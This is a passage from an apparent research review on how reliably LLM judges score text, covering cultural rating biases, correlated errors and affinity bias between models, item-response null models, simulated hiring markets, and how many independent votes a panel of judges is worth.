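| Images | Distance from American raters | Distance from Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |

The choice of images explains at least part of the models' lean toward the Chinese raters. On most of the images that divided the groups, the Chinese raters gave higher scores. A judge that rarely scores below 3 will end up closer to whichever group is more generous, so a set of images that the Americans scored higher could have produced the opposite lean. The models hardly distinguished between American and Chinese images. American raters scored the American images 2.20 points higher than the Chinese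 ones, and Chinese raters scored the Chinese images 0.85 points higher, while the models scored the American images 0.16 points higher.

Lee and colleagues argue that the models' lean toward the Chinese ratings is more than a side effect of generous scoring, because it persisted when they changed the prompt. They measured it on a scale where −1 is the Chinese consensus and +1 the American one. The models averaged −0.35 for Chinese images, which is equivalent to scoring an image 3.35 when the Chinese raters gave it a 4 and the Americans gave it a 2. When a persona prompt told the models to answer as a typical American, the average moved to −0.20, and only one of the six models, Llama 4 Scout, ended up on the American side of the midpoint.

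This doesn't fully separate the two failures. Even with the most effective American persona, only 22% to 27% of the models' ratings were a 1 or a 2 for images that the Americans had scored that low. Most of the models' tendency to avoid low scores persisted, and it could account for much of the remaining lean. The evidence is therefore stronger for the first failure than for the second.

Giving the models examples made their judgments worse. The researchers showed them five images with human ratings, one for each score from 1 to 5, before asking for a score. The models then gave more 5s but no more low scores, and the lean on Chinese images grew from −0.35 to between −0.40 and −0.44. Whether the sample ratings came from Americans or from Chinese people made almost no difference, which suggests that the models weren't learning either group's standard from them. Adding examples to the American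 persona also undid about half of the improvement from the persona.

The developer's home country mattered little too. American and Chinese models both leaned towards the Chinese raters on Chinese images, and the difference between them was about 0.1 points. The same pattern appeared in a weaker form in a small check with 60 real photographs.

### Stories for five African communities

VOIR DIRE shows that the same judge can work better for one group than for another. Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cultural Alignment*, found differences of this kind with stories that models wrote for particular readers. The stories were about everyday life with diabetes, and each had four short, illustrated paragraphs. Nineteen people from five communities scored about 40 stories written for their own community on how well they fit its culture, from 0 to 100. Five LLM judges, including GPT-5.5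 and Kimi K2.6, used the same scoring guide.

The table compares the judges with the raters' average scores. It also shows how well the raters agreed among themselves, measured by the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when all raters give identical scores. Ochieng and colleagues give a single range for three of the communities.

| Community | Agreement among raters | Judges' correlation with raters |
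|---|---|---|
| Luo (Kenya) | 0.60–0.63 | 0.82–0.89 |
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 0.81 | 0.67–0.80 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 0.60–0.63 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 0.33 | 0.39–0.51 |
| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 0.60–0.63 | 0.26–0.40 |

Each correlation is imprecise because there were only about 40 stories per community, but the gap between the Luo and AmaXhosa results is too wide to be chance. Disagreement among the raters can't explain the gap, because the two groups of raters were about equally consistent. A developer who had validated these judges on Luo stories would have had good reason to trust them, but would have been wrong to trust them on AmaXhosa stories.

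Another explanation for the Xichangana result is that the raters scored nearly all the stories low, with an average of 24.5 and a standard deviation of 4.5, which left little variation for a judge to track. The more serious problem is that the judges scored these stories 35 to 45 points higher than the raters did. With a pass mark of 50, they would have passed a typical story that the community thought very poor. The Xichangana stories were the only ones in Portuguese, and language alone can shift a judge's scores. GPT-5.5 and Kimi made the opposite error on the Kikuyu stories and scored them 14 to 16 points lower than the raters did.

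In group discussions, the raters described both thin and thick errors. One AmaXhosa story presented *umxhentso*, a traditional dance, as a food. A Xichangana participant noticed grammar typical of Brazilian Portuguese, and another pointed out that nobody wears a hat to a medical appointment. Some stories could have come from "anybody from any culture", as one participant put it, but contained no mistakes, so a judge that looks for errors has no basis for marking them down.

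### Fluent answers about Igbo culture

A judge may also assess language well but culture poorly. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, had seven models answer 59 questions about the customs of the Igbo people of Nigeria, such as how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five parts. The models answered in English and in Igbo. A native-speaking linguist and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1,238 answers from 0 to 2 on several qualities.

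The linguist and Gemini agreed closely on the quality of the language (a weighted kappa of 0.83), but their kappa for cultural accuracy was only 0.11. The linguist's average accuracy score was 0.05, and Gemini's was 0.57. The two gave different accuracy scores to 40% of the answers, so the low kappa reflects real disagreement, unlike some of the misleadingly low kappas in Fu and Liu's multilingual study.

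Some of the gap may come from the linguist, who scored the answers alone and was told to choose the lower score when in doubt. A second expert might have given more partial credit, but the gap is so large that strictness is unlikely to explain all of it. Gemini also had trouble with the subject itself. When it took the same test, it chose the right option out of four 97% of the time, but the linguist rated only 26% of its explanations fully correct when it had to write its own. A judge that has to assess an explanation without a reference answer needs the ability to produce a right answer more than the ability to recognise one in a list.

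### Why some judges match people well

Two other studies found good agreement between model judges and human annotators on cultural questions. *CURE* (Vo and Koyejo, 2026) had models explain whether a behaviour was acceptable in a given culture, and GPT-5 scored the explanations. Three trained annotators also scored 400 of them. GPT-5's scores correlated with theirs at 0.72 to 0.81, and on whether an answer was correct the kappa was 0.79, close to the 0.82 among the annotators. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) used two smaller judges to decide whether a model's advice followed a country's norms, and their kappas with human annotators were 0.72 and 0.73.

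The judges in these studies probably did better because they needed to know much less. Arif and colleagues gave their judges the documented norm, for example that people in Indonesia don't open a present immediately on receiving it. The judge only had to decide whether advice to set the present aside followed that norm. Most of Vo and Koyejo's prompts also contained the norm, and the judge had to decide whether the explanation captured it. These are reading tasks, similar to the maths questions on which GPT-4 made far fewer mistakes once it had a reference solution. The judges were also newer than the one in the Igbo study, but that can't be the main reason, because the judges of the African stories and of the responses in *JuICE* were equally recent.

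One result fits less well. GPT-5's agreement with the annotators was highest, at 0.81, on the meaning of cultural symbols, although the published prompt for that task has a place for the symbol but none for its meaning. The prompt still named the symbol, whereas a judge of the jasmine story would first have had to notice that the scent mattered.

The human standard was different too. The scenarios in Vo and Koyejo's benchmarks cover well over a hundred countries, so three annotators can't have been native to more than a few of the cultures they assessed. Arif and colleagues gave their annotators the same norms as the judges. A model should agree more often with a person who works from the same written norm than with one who relies on a lifetime of experience. High agreement in these studies shows that a judge can apply a norm, but it is little evidence of whether the judge would notice an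 error that nobody had described in advance.

Giving a judge the norm also makes the judge depend on whoever wrote it. Arif and colleagues tested this with three models that gave advice rather than verdicts. When the prompt named only the country, between 58% and 75% of the advice followed the documented norm. This fell to between 16% and 43% when the prompt also stated the opposite of the norm, even though the models had often learned the correct one. Judges may not be as easily misled, but if they are, an outdated or stereotyped norm in a widely used scoring prompt would lead to the same wrong verdict wherever people used the prompt.

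## Whether different models make the same mistakes

Using several models helps less the more often they make the same mistakes. Two 2025 studies found that models from different companies share many mistakes, and that accurate models share more of them. A 2026 reanalysis showed that much of this overlap disappears after accounting for some questions being harder than others. But a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is judging will miss that mistake, even if they both make it because the question is hard.

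### Why agreement alone proves little

Raw agreement between two models rises with their accuracy, even if they have nothing else in common. If each answers 90% of questions correctly, they will both be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the questions by chance alone, compared with 25% if each is 50% accurate. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that agreement can also have several causes. Two models may have reached the same answer independently, seen the same test questions in training, or picked up the same habits from similar training.

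An older measure, error consistency, corrects for accuracy with the kappa formula, (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement). It records only whether each answer is right or wrong, so two models that give different wrong answers count as agreeing. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula but redefines observed and expected agreement to produce a new measure, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement).

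CAPA uses the probability that each model assigns to each option of a multiple-choice question. For the observed agreement, one multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option, adds up the products and averages the sums over all questions. The result is how often the models would agree if each drew its answers at random from its own probabilities. If p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and every question has k options, the expected agreement is

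p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (k − 1)

The null model assumes that whether one language model answers a question correctly is unrelated to whether the other does, and that each model's wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means the two language models agree as often as the null model predicts, and a value near 1 means they give nearly identical answers.

Goel and colleagues give an example with two questions, each with options A and B:

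| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 (A is correct) | A 0.9, B 0.1 | A 0.7, B 0.3 | 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66 |
| Question 2 (B is correct) | A 0.8, B 0.2 | A 0.6, B 0.4 | 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56 |

The observed agreement is 0.61. Each model gives the correct option an average probability of 0.55, so the expected agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. CAPA is 0.105 / 0.495, or 0.21. Error consistency would be 1, because both models' most likely answer is right on the first question and wrong on the second.

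Because CAPA uses the probabilities models give to each option, it depends on how confident the models are. Two identical models that always gave 50% to each of two options would have a CAPA of 0, so a pair of confident models can appear more alike than a pair of hesitant ones.

### Similar models get higher scores

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test judges for affinity bias. They took 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and had 39 models answer each one twice, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. Nine judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters then decided whether each free-form answer was right, without seeing a reference answer. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model was to each judge.

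The more similar a model was to the judge, the more of its answers the judge accepted, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy could explain much of this, since an accurate model will both resemble an accurate judge and give more right answers. The researchers therefore calculated partial correlations, which correlate similarity and score after removing the part of each that the model's accuracy predicts. These ranged from 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B and the two Gemma 2 judges, and were statistically significant for all nine judges. Squaring them shows that similarity accounts for 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy leaves unexplained.

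Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B answered 41% correctly and Llama-3.1-70B answered 51% correctly.

A weakness of this comparison is that the accuracy figures come from multiple-choice questions, while the judges scored free-form answers. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models (those trained further to follow instructions) did better in free form than expected from their multiple-choice results. Five of the nine judges belong to these two families, so some of the extra credit they gave to models in their own family may have been fair. The Llama and Ministral judges also favoured similar models, so this is probably not the whole explanation. Goel and colleagues also acknowledge that a correlation can't establish the cause. Establishing it would require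 making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

The judges in this experiment had to decide whether an answer was true. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model that wrote the answer will accept it, so the bias need not involve taste or recognising an author. Goel and colleagues compared the judges with a panel of five models that was given the correct answers, and found that most of the judges accepted too many wrong answers.

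There is less evidence about open-ended answers. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimated that GPT-4, when judging chatbots' answers, gave models from its own developer a bonus of 0.41 on the Bradley–Terry scale, enough to win 60% of otherwise even contests. But correcting for the bonus raised those models' estimated ability, when removing an unfair advantage should lower it, so the estimate needs confirmation.

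### The same wrong answers

A simpler way to look for shared mistakes is to count how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions they both get wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using results from two public leaderboards, Stanford University's HELM and one on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models anyone can download.

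| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Options per question | 4 | mostly 10 |
| Same wrong answer, if both are wrong | 60% | 42.3% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| Pairs of models above the random figure | 97.5% | 100% |

Some pairs of models made almost identical errors. Two Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, which is unsurprising because one is an extension of the other. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so 99.87% of the time, and the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Someone who chooses judges from two different companies could therefore still get two that make nearly the same mistakes.

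Kim and colleagues then used regressions to find which pairs of models overlap most. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the overlap and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy had a larger effect. For two HELM models from different companies, the regression predicts the same wrong answer in 74% of joint errors if both models are one standard deviation above average accuracy, and in 52% if both are one standard deviation below. The corresponding figures on Hugging Face, for models with different architectures, are 45% and 39%.

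Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Similarity rose with accuracy, even when they counted only each model's top choice, so confidence alone doesn't explain the trend. The trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models. In one comparison, for example, the base versions of Falcon3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had a CAPA of 0.04, and the instruction-tuned versions had 0.17. Developers may have used similar data for instruction tuning, but instruction-tuned models also tend to be overconfident, which can raise CAPA by itself.

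Part of the trend may have a harmless cause. A weak model that guesses spreads its wrong answers over the options, while a strong model mostly goes wrong on questions where one wrong option looks convincing. Mistakes in the answer key also make models' errors look more alike, because all the models that know the right answer are marked wrong for giving it.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem of tempting options by having 15 small models estimate quantities instead of choosing answers. The average errors of two models correlated at 0.83, or at 0.60 to 0.69 with methods less sensitive to extremely large or small quantities. Models of the same family were not clearly more alike than others. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them made little difference. The questions themselves could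 still have misled all the models in the same way.

Forecasters' errors can correlate strongly just because they are measured against the same outcomes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 events and subtracted the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) from each forecast. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average. But two forecasters who always answered 50% would have errors of −0.5 for every event that happened and +0.5 for every event that didn't, so their errors would correlate perfectly even if they had never seen the same information. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but it comes from earlier research, not from people forecasting these events.

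The same problem affects a third data set from Kim and colleagues, in which 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand and subtracted their ratings from the models'. The differences correlated at about 0.65 for a typical pair of models. If the researchers rated a résumé too low, every model would seem to have overrated it, so some of this correlation may come from errors in the human ratings.

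### How shared mistakes change a score

Suppose that a judge marks an exam by comparing a model's answers with its own. The judge would get 80% of the questions right and the model gets 60% right, divided as follows:

| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Model wrong | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The judge accepts the 55% of answers where both are right and rejects the 25% where only the model is wrong. It also rejects the 5% where only the model is right, because those answers differ from its own. In the remaining 15%, it accepts the model's answer if both have made the same mistake. If s is the share of joint errors in which they give the same wrong answer, the judge reports an accuracy of

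0.55 + s × 0.15

With s = 0.6, as on HELM, the judge's estimate is 0.64, four points too high. With s = 1/3, the value for random wrong answers on a test with four options, the estimate is 0.60. This second estimate is correct only because the 5% of answers the judge wrongly accepts offset the 5% it wrongly rejects, and one verdict in ten is still wrong.

The judge underrates a model that is better than itself. Suppose a second model is right on 90% of the questions, with the model and the judge both right on 76% and both wrong on 6%. At s = 0.6, the judge gives the model a score of 0.76 + 0.036, or about 0.80. The true gap of 30 points between the two models shrinks to 16, because the judge measures agreement with its own answers.

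Kim and colleagues found this pattern on both leaderboards when they used the most accurate model from each company or architecture as the judge. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company or architecture, and to underrate more accurate ones. The overrating depends on shared mistakes, but the underrating doesn't, because a judge that marks by its own answers will mark correct answers wrong whenever its own are wrong.

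This method is stricter than ordinary LLM judging. A judge that reads an answer and its reasoning may recognise a right answer that it couldn't have found itself. But the judges in Goel and colleagues' experiment read free-form answers, and they also accepted too many wrong ones.

### A simulated hiring market

Kim and colleagues used the résumé ratings to simulate hiring by firms with the same or different models. In the first simulation, all firms advertised the same job and interviewed the top quarter of the 60 applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. If all 20 used the same model and prompt, 75% would get none. With 20 different models, about 20% got none. This share was slightly higher when all the models came from one company, or when each firm used a company's latest model, than when firms picked models at random.

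Using different models therefore helped a lot, but much less than independent rankings would have. It is unclear how much of the remaining exclusion was unfair. The résumés included 20 from each of three fields, so about 40 of the 60 applicants were from a different field than the job, and good recruiters would also agree on rejecting many of them. Without a comparison to human recruiters, we can't attribute the 20% to shared mistakes.

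In the second simulation, each of 30 firms could hire one person, and applicants had random preferences among the firms. A standard procedure then found a stable matching, in which no firm and applicant would both prefer each other to the match they got. This changed who benefited from a shared model. Applicants who found jobs got firms they liked better, on average, when all firms used one model, because the applicants it ranked highest had many offers to choose from. This average excludes applicants who didn't find a job.

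Sending many applications also helped less when all firms used the same model, because each further application went to the same evaluator. Under random rankings, someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one. With one shared model, they were only about twice as likely.

Kim and colleagues compared the hires with their own ratings for a smaller group of 30 applicants and 15 firms. Among the markets that used LLMs, the applicants they had rated highest did worst when every firm used the same randomly chosen model and best when each firm used one of the latest models from five companies. These latest models were more alike than a random selection but also more accurate, so in this simulation the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

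### Similar models or hard questions?

Kim and colleagues acknowledged that their measure ignores how hard a question is and how tempting its wrong answers are. Differences in difficulty alone can make two models fail together more often than their accuracy predicts. In a hypothetical test, half the questions are easy and half are hard. Two models each have a 90% chance of answering an easy question correctly and a 50% chance with a hard one, and their errors are independent at each level of difficulty. Each model is right 70% of the time, so a null model based on accuracy predicts that both will be wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of questions. But they are both wrong on 1% of the easy questions and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% overall.

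Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, added difficulty to the null model and reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards. Nikhil Garg had also worked on the study with Kim. They used item response theory, a method that designers of school and psychological tests use to separate the ability of the test-takers from the difficulty of the questions. In its simplest version, the probability that model j gets item i right is

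Φ(a(i) × θ(j) + d(i))

Here θ(j) is the model's ability, d(i) is how easy the item is, and a(i) is how much ability matters for that item. The function Φ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. If a(i) is 1, a model with an ability of 1 has a 98% chance of being right on an item with d = 1 and a 16% chance on one with d = −2.

The researchers estimated all these values from the leaderboard results. They then subtracted the predicted probability from the actual result, scored as 1 or 0, and checked whether the differences correlated between two models. A positive correlation means the models succeed and fail together more often than expected from their abilities and the items' difficulty.

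To capture wrong answers that models are prone to choose, Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as a separate item. A model gets an item right by choosing a correct option or by not choosing a wrong one, so a wrong option that most models choose counts as a difficult item. Using whole questions as items gave similar results.

The excess agreement shrank sharply on both leaderboards when the null model accounted for difficulty, and little of it remained on HELM. Some strong positive correlations became slightly negative.

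Goel and colleagues had also found that similarity was nearly the same for easy and hard questions, and slightly higher for the hardest. They concluded that difficulty could not explain why better models are more alike. But their check doesn't show how much similarity would remain if the expected agreement accounted for each question's difficulty, as it does in the later analysis.

### How a null model can explain too much

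Adding difficulty to the null model is reasonable, but one could also add each model's skill in mathematics, law and so on. Jo and colleagues prove that this process has no natural end. For any pattern of right and wrong answers, however strongly the models agree, there is a null model under which their answers are independent.

In the proof, each question has a hidden property, which is the complete list of models that get it right. Given this list, every model's chance of success on the question is either 0 or 1, so no correlation between models remains. With m models there are at most 2ᵐ such lists. This null model fits the data perfectly but does not explain it. In practice, too, the leftover correlations on both leaderboards fell towards zero as Jo and colleagues increased the number of separate abilities assigned to each model, up to 64.

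The choice of null model therefore depends on the question. An analyst who wants to know whether similar training makes models alike should probably control for difficulty. Also controlling for each model's family would remove the effect under study.

The set of models also matters, because the difficulty of a question has to be estimated from their answers. Suppose the set consists of ten copies of one model, which gets 70 questions right and 30 wrong. The method will estimate that 70 questions are trivially easy and 30 are impossibly hard. It will then predict every answer, so the ten copies will show no excess agreement. If the set also includes other models that can answer some of the 30, the estimated difficulty of those questions falls, and the copies' shared failures on them show up as excess agreement.

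Jo and colleagues saw this in real data. When they analysed only OpenAI's models from HELM, the models hardly seemed correlated, but correlations appeared as the researchers added models from other companies. They repeated the test with 57 simpler programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty of these used the same method, random forests. The researchers found almost no excess agreement when they analysed those forty alone, and it appeared only when they added other kinds of programs.

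Any analysis that estimates a difficulty for every question has a related limit. The estimate forces the models' residuals on each question to roughly cancel out, so the average pair of models can't look much alike. A weakness common to all the models is counted as part of the difficulty, and the method can detect only that some pairs are more alike than others.

The HELM models may therefore be independent apart from ability and difficulty, or they may all be so similar that the method can't detect it. Jo and colleagues say they can't tell from their data which is true. The Hugging Face models are more varied, and their results are clearer. When the researchers allowed for two abilities instead of one, these models fell into two clusters that matched their families and contributors rather than their overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects. This is good evidence of some similarity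 due to shared origins.

Other studies also disagree about how many shared errors remain after accounting for overall skill. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. The strongest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. After correcting for this preference, Ali found only a marginal excess of such grouping, linked to that model and two pairs of near-duplicates.

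By contrast, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports an average partial correlation of 0.84 among the best of ten models after controlling for each question's average result. But it used only 62 questions, and an average that includes weaker models may not reflect which questions are hard for the best ones.

### Why shared difficulty still misleads a judge

In the marking example, a judge with 80% accuracy and a model with 60% accuracy were both wrong on 15% of the questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. Hard questions could explain the whole difference, and an analysis like that of Jo and colleagues might then show no excess agreement. The judge would still accept every wrong answer it shares with the model, which is 9% of all answers when s = 0.6. If the errors were independent and the wrong options were chosen at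 random, the figure would be 2.7%.

The right remedy depends on why models make the same mistakes. If two models share mistakes because their training was similar, a judge that was trained differently may catch them. If the question is hard for every model, using a different model won't help much, but a reference answer or a knowledgeable person might.

"Hard" here also means hard for the models in the data. If every LLM judge overlooked the error about jasmine in the Indonesian story, item response theory would classify it as difficult, although many Javanese readers would notice it at once. A null model fitted only to LLMs can therefore hide errors that a human reader would catch.

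*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on actual judging. It compares three LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with two "decision models" (Jev and Perplexity's Decider), which write no reasoning and return only a probability for each permitted verdict. All five rated texts such as learners' essays and chatbot replies against the same criteria. The researchers selected each decision model's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of texts. For each decision model, this gave 84 errors and 252 verdicts from the three LLM judges.

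| Decision model | LLM verdicts that repeat its error | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

The expected figures are how often each LLM judge gave the same wrong rating to other texts with the same criterion and human rating, so they already allow for general strictness. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated Jev's confident errors almost as often, in 94.8% of verdicts. Across all of Jev's errors, the overlap was smaller but still 19 to 34 percentage points higher than expected on six of the seven sets.

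The baseline does not allow for some texts being misleading, so these results don't show whether the models make the same mistakes because they are alike or because the texts are hard. Some of the errors are also debatable, since on the sets with several human raters, the raters had disagreed with one another in 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. The judges' verdict may sometimes have been as defensible as the official one. Shared training may also have contributed, because the Decider's developers used an OpenAI model to label some of its training data. But where the human rating was right, an LLM judge asked to check one of these confident errors would usually have confirmed it, which limits what a panel of such judges can correct.

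## What more judges and human labels can repair

Language models share so many mistakes that a panel of judges is worth far fewer independent votes than it has members. People who distrust a single judge often add more and go by the majority, which therefore helps less than the panel's size suggests. In two 2026 studies, panels of nine and 21 judges were each worth between two and three independent votes, and only one of the two panels did better than its best member. Human labels can correct a judge's average score for a group of texts but not its verdict on any one text, and using them this way saves less human work than developers might hope.

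### Why people use panels

The case for panels dates back to at least 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet showed that if every member of a jury is more likely to be right than wrong, and the members decide independently, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the jury grows, approaching certainty. If each juror is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of nine 90%. This gain depends on the jurors deciding independently. If all nine take their opinion from the same newspaper, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single juror.

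In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing one large LLM judge with a panel of three small ones: Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Command R from Cohere, where the researchers worked. Given a question and a reference answer, each judge decided whether a model's answer was correct. On three sets of questions, the panel's vote agreed with human annotators more closely than GPT-4's verdict did, at less than a seventh of the cost.

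The panel's largest lead over GPT-4 was on a set called Natural Questions, where the panel had a kappa of 0.76 and GPT-4 had 0.63. Part of that gap came from the prompt, since GPT-4's kappa rose to 0.73 when the researchers told it not to "overthink". The panel's lead over its own members was much smaller. Haiku alone had a kappa of 0.75 on Natural Questions, and on one of the other two sets it did slightly better than the panel.

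The panel also reduced self-preference. On one set of harder questions, each model's answers got their most inflated score from the model itself. A panel dilutes this kind of bias because only one member has it, but it can't dilute a bias that all its members share, such as the preference for LLM-written product descriptions.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Suppose that each of k judges is wrong with probability ε, and that the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. If an error counts as 1 and a right verdict as 0, the variance of the panel's average, which *SLMJury* (2026) also uses to explain why juries help so little, is

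ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

For m independent judges, the variance would be ε(1 − ε) / m. The effective number of votes is the m that makes the two equal:

m = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey statistics, where neighbours who answer alike provide less information than strangers. A panel of k judges is worth k votes if ρ is 0 and one vote if ρ is 1. Nine judges whose errors have an average correlation of 0.391 are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. As k grows, the effective number of votes, m, approaches 1/ρ, which is about 2.6 here.

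| Judges | Effective votes, ρ = 0.391 | Effective votes, ρ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.68 | 2.14 |
| 5 | 1.95 | 2.78 |
| 9 | 2.18 | 3.46 |
| 100 | 2.52 | 4.81 |
| No limit | 2.56 | 5.00 |

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.20 are worth more than any number of judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.391. Finding judges that make different mistakes therefore helps more than adding judges of the same kind.

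### Nine models and a hundred people

The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two of the three data sets, MNLI and SNLI, the judges read two sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, they chose between two hypotheses. Each item had labels from a hundred people, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct.

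To estimate what independent judges would achieve, Kohli sorted the 1,000 items from each set into three groups by how much people had disagreed about them. He measured how often each model gave each answer in each group, then simulated panels whose members drew their answers independently at those rates.

| Data set | Effective votes | Independent prediction | Actual panel | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
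| MNLI | 2.18 | 94.0% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 91.7% | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 96.3% | 88.7% | 91.2% |

The panel fell short of the prediction by 8 to 22 percentage points. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time.

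The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because Kohli needed the human labels to know which judge was best. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. The average judge was right on 67.5% of the MNLI items, so someone picking a judge without labels would have done better with the panel. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) recommends panels of three or four models from different families partly for this reason, although it acknowledges that voting doesn't beat the strongest member when the members' abilities differ widely.

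Varying the prompt or the label order barely changed the effective number of votes on MNLI, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped either. The average correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different ones. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

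Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes. One method, Dawid–Skene, infers each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement, without labels. Another gives more weight to judges with a better record on labelled items. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and the independent prediction on any data set. A method that also accounts for which judges make similar errors closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI.

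At least one judge had the right answer on about 230 of the roughly 280 MNLI items that the panel got wrong. These methods failed because the votes alone rarely show which judge to believe.

Other studies have found equally small gains. In *SLMJury*, the best of ten three-judge juries was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. Letting judges debate made them less accurate than the strongest debater alone. Rao and Callison-Burch took the median rating of three or four judges on seven sets of texts. The median was not clearly better than the best single judge on any of the sets, even when the panel used more expensive models.

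Human raters seem to do better. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people is worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the data set. However, he drew ten labels for each item from the hundred available and treated the raters as interchangeable, rather than following individuals. The comparison also favours people because the right answer is defined as the one most of the hundred chose, so any error that most of them share counts as correct. The figures are good evidence that the nine models depart from the human majority together, but they exaggerate how independent people are.

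### Easy for people, hard for models

Kohli's conclusion about difficulty seems to contradict that of Jo and colleagues. In their leaderboard data, most excess agreement disappeared once they allowed for difficulty, but Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the MNLI gap to it, or 13.5% with ten groups of items instead of three. When he shuffled each judge's errors among items in the same group, the average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. At that level, nine judges would be worth about six independent votes.

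The two studies measure difficulty differently. Suppose 95 of 100 people answer a question correctly and all nine models get it wrong. Kohli's method classifies the question as easy, so the shared failure counts as excess agreement. A method that infers difficulty from the models' own results would classify it as hard and find no excess, as with the error about jasmine.

Human disagreement is a poor guide to which items are hard for models. On MNLI, its correlation with disagreement among the judges was only 0.30, so items that Kohli groups together can differ greatly in difficulty for models. Some of the correlation he attributes to dependence may come from items that would be hard for any model, regardless of training. His method is therefore better suited to checking whether a panel can stand in for human readers than to finding out why models fail together.

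Some of the shared errors may also be defensible readings. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of items on which people disagreed most. But even on 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes.

### A panel that beat its best member

Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, had more success with a panel at Amazon. They created 21 judges by giving seven models three different prompts each. The judges read 12,726 artificial product listings in four languages and decided whether each one confirmed a stated detail, contradicted it or did neither. For example, a listing for a laptop stand with a "Silver Finish" confirms that the stand is silver but gives no information about its weight.

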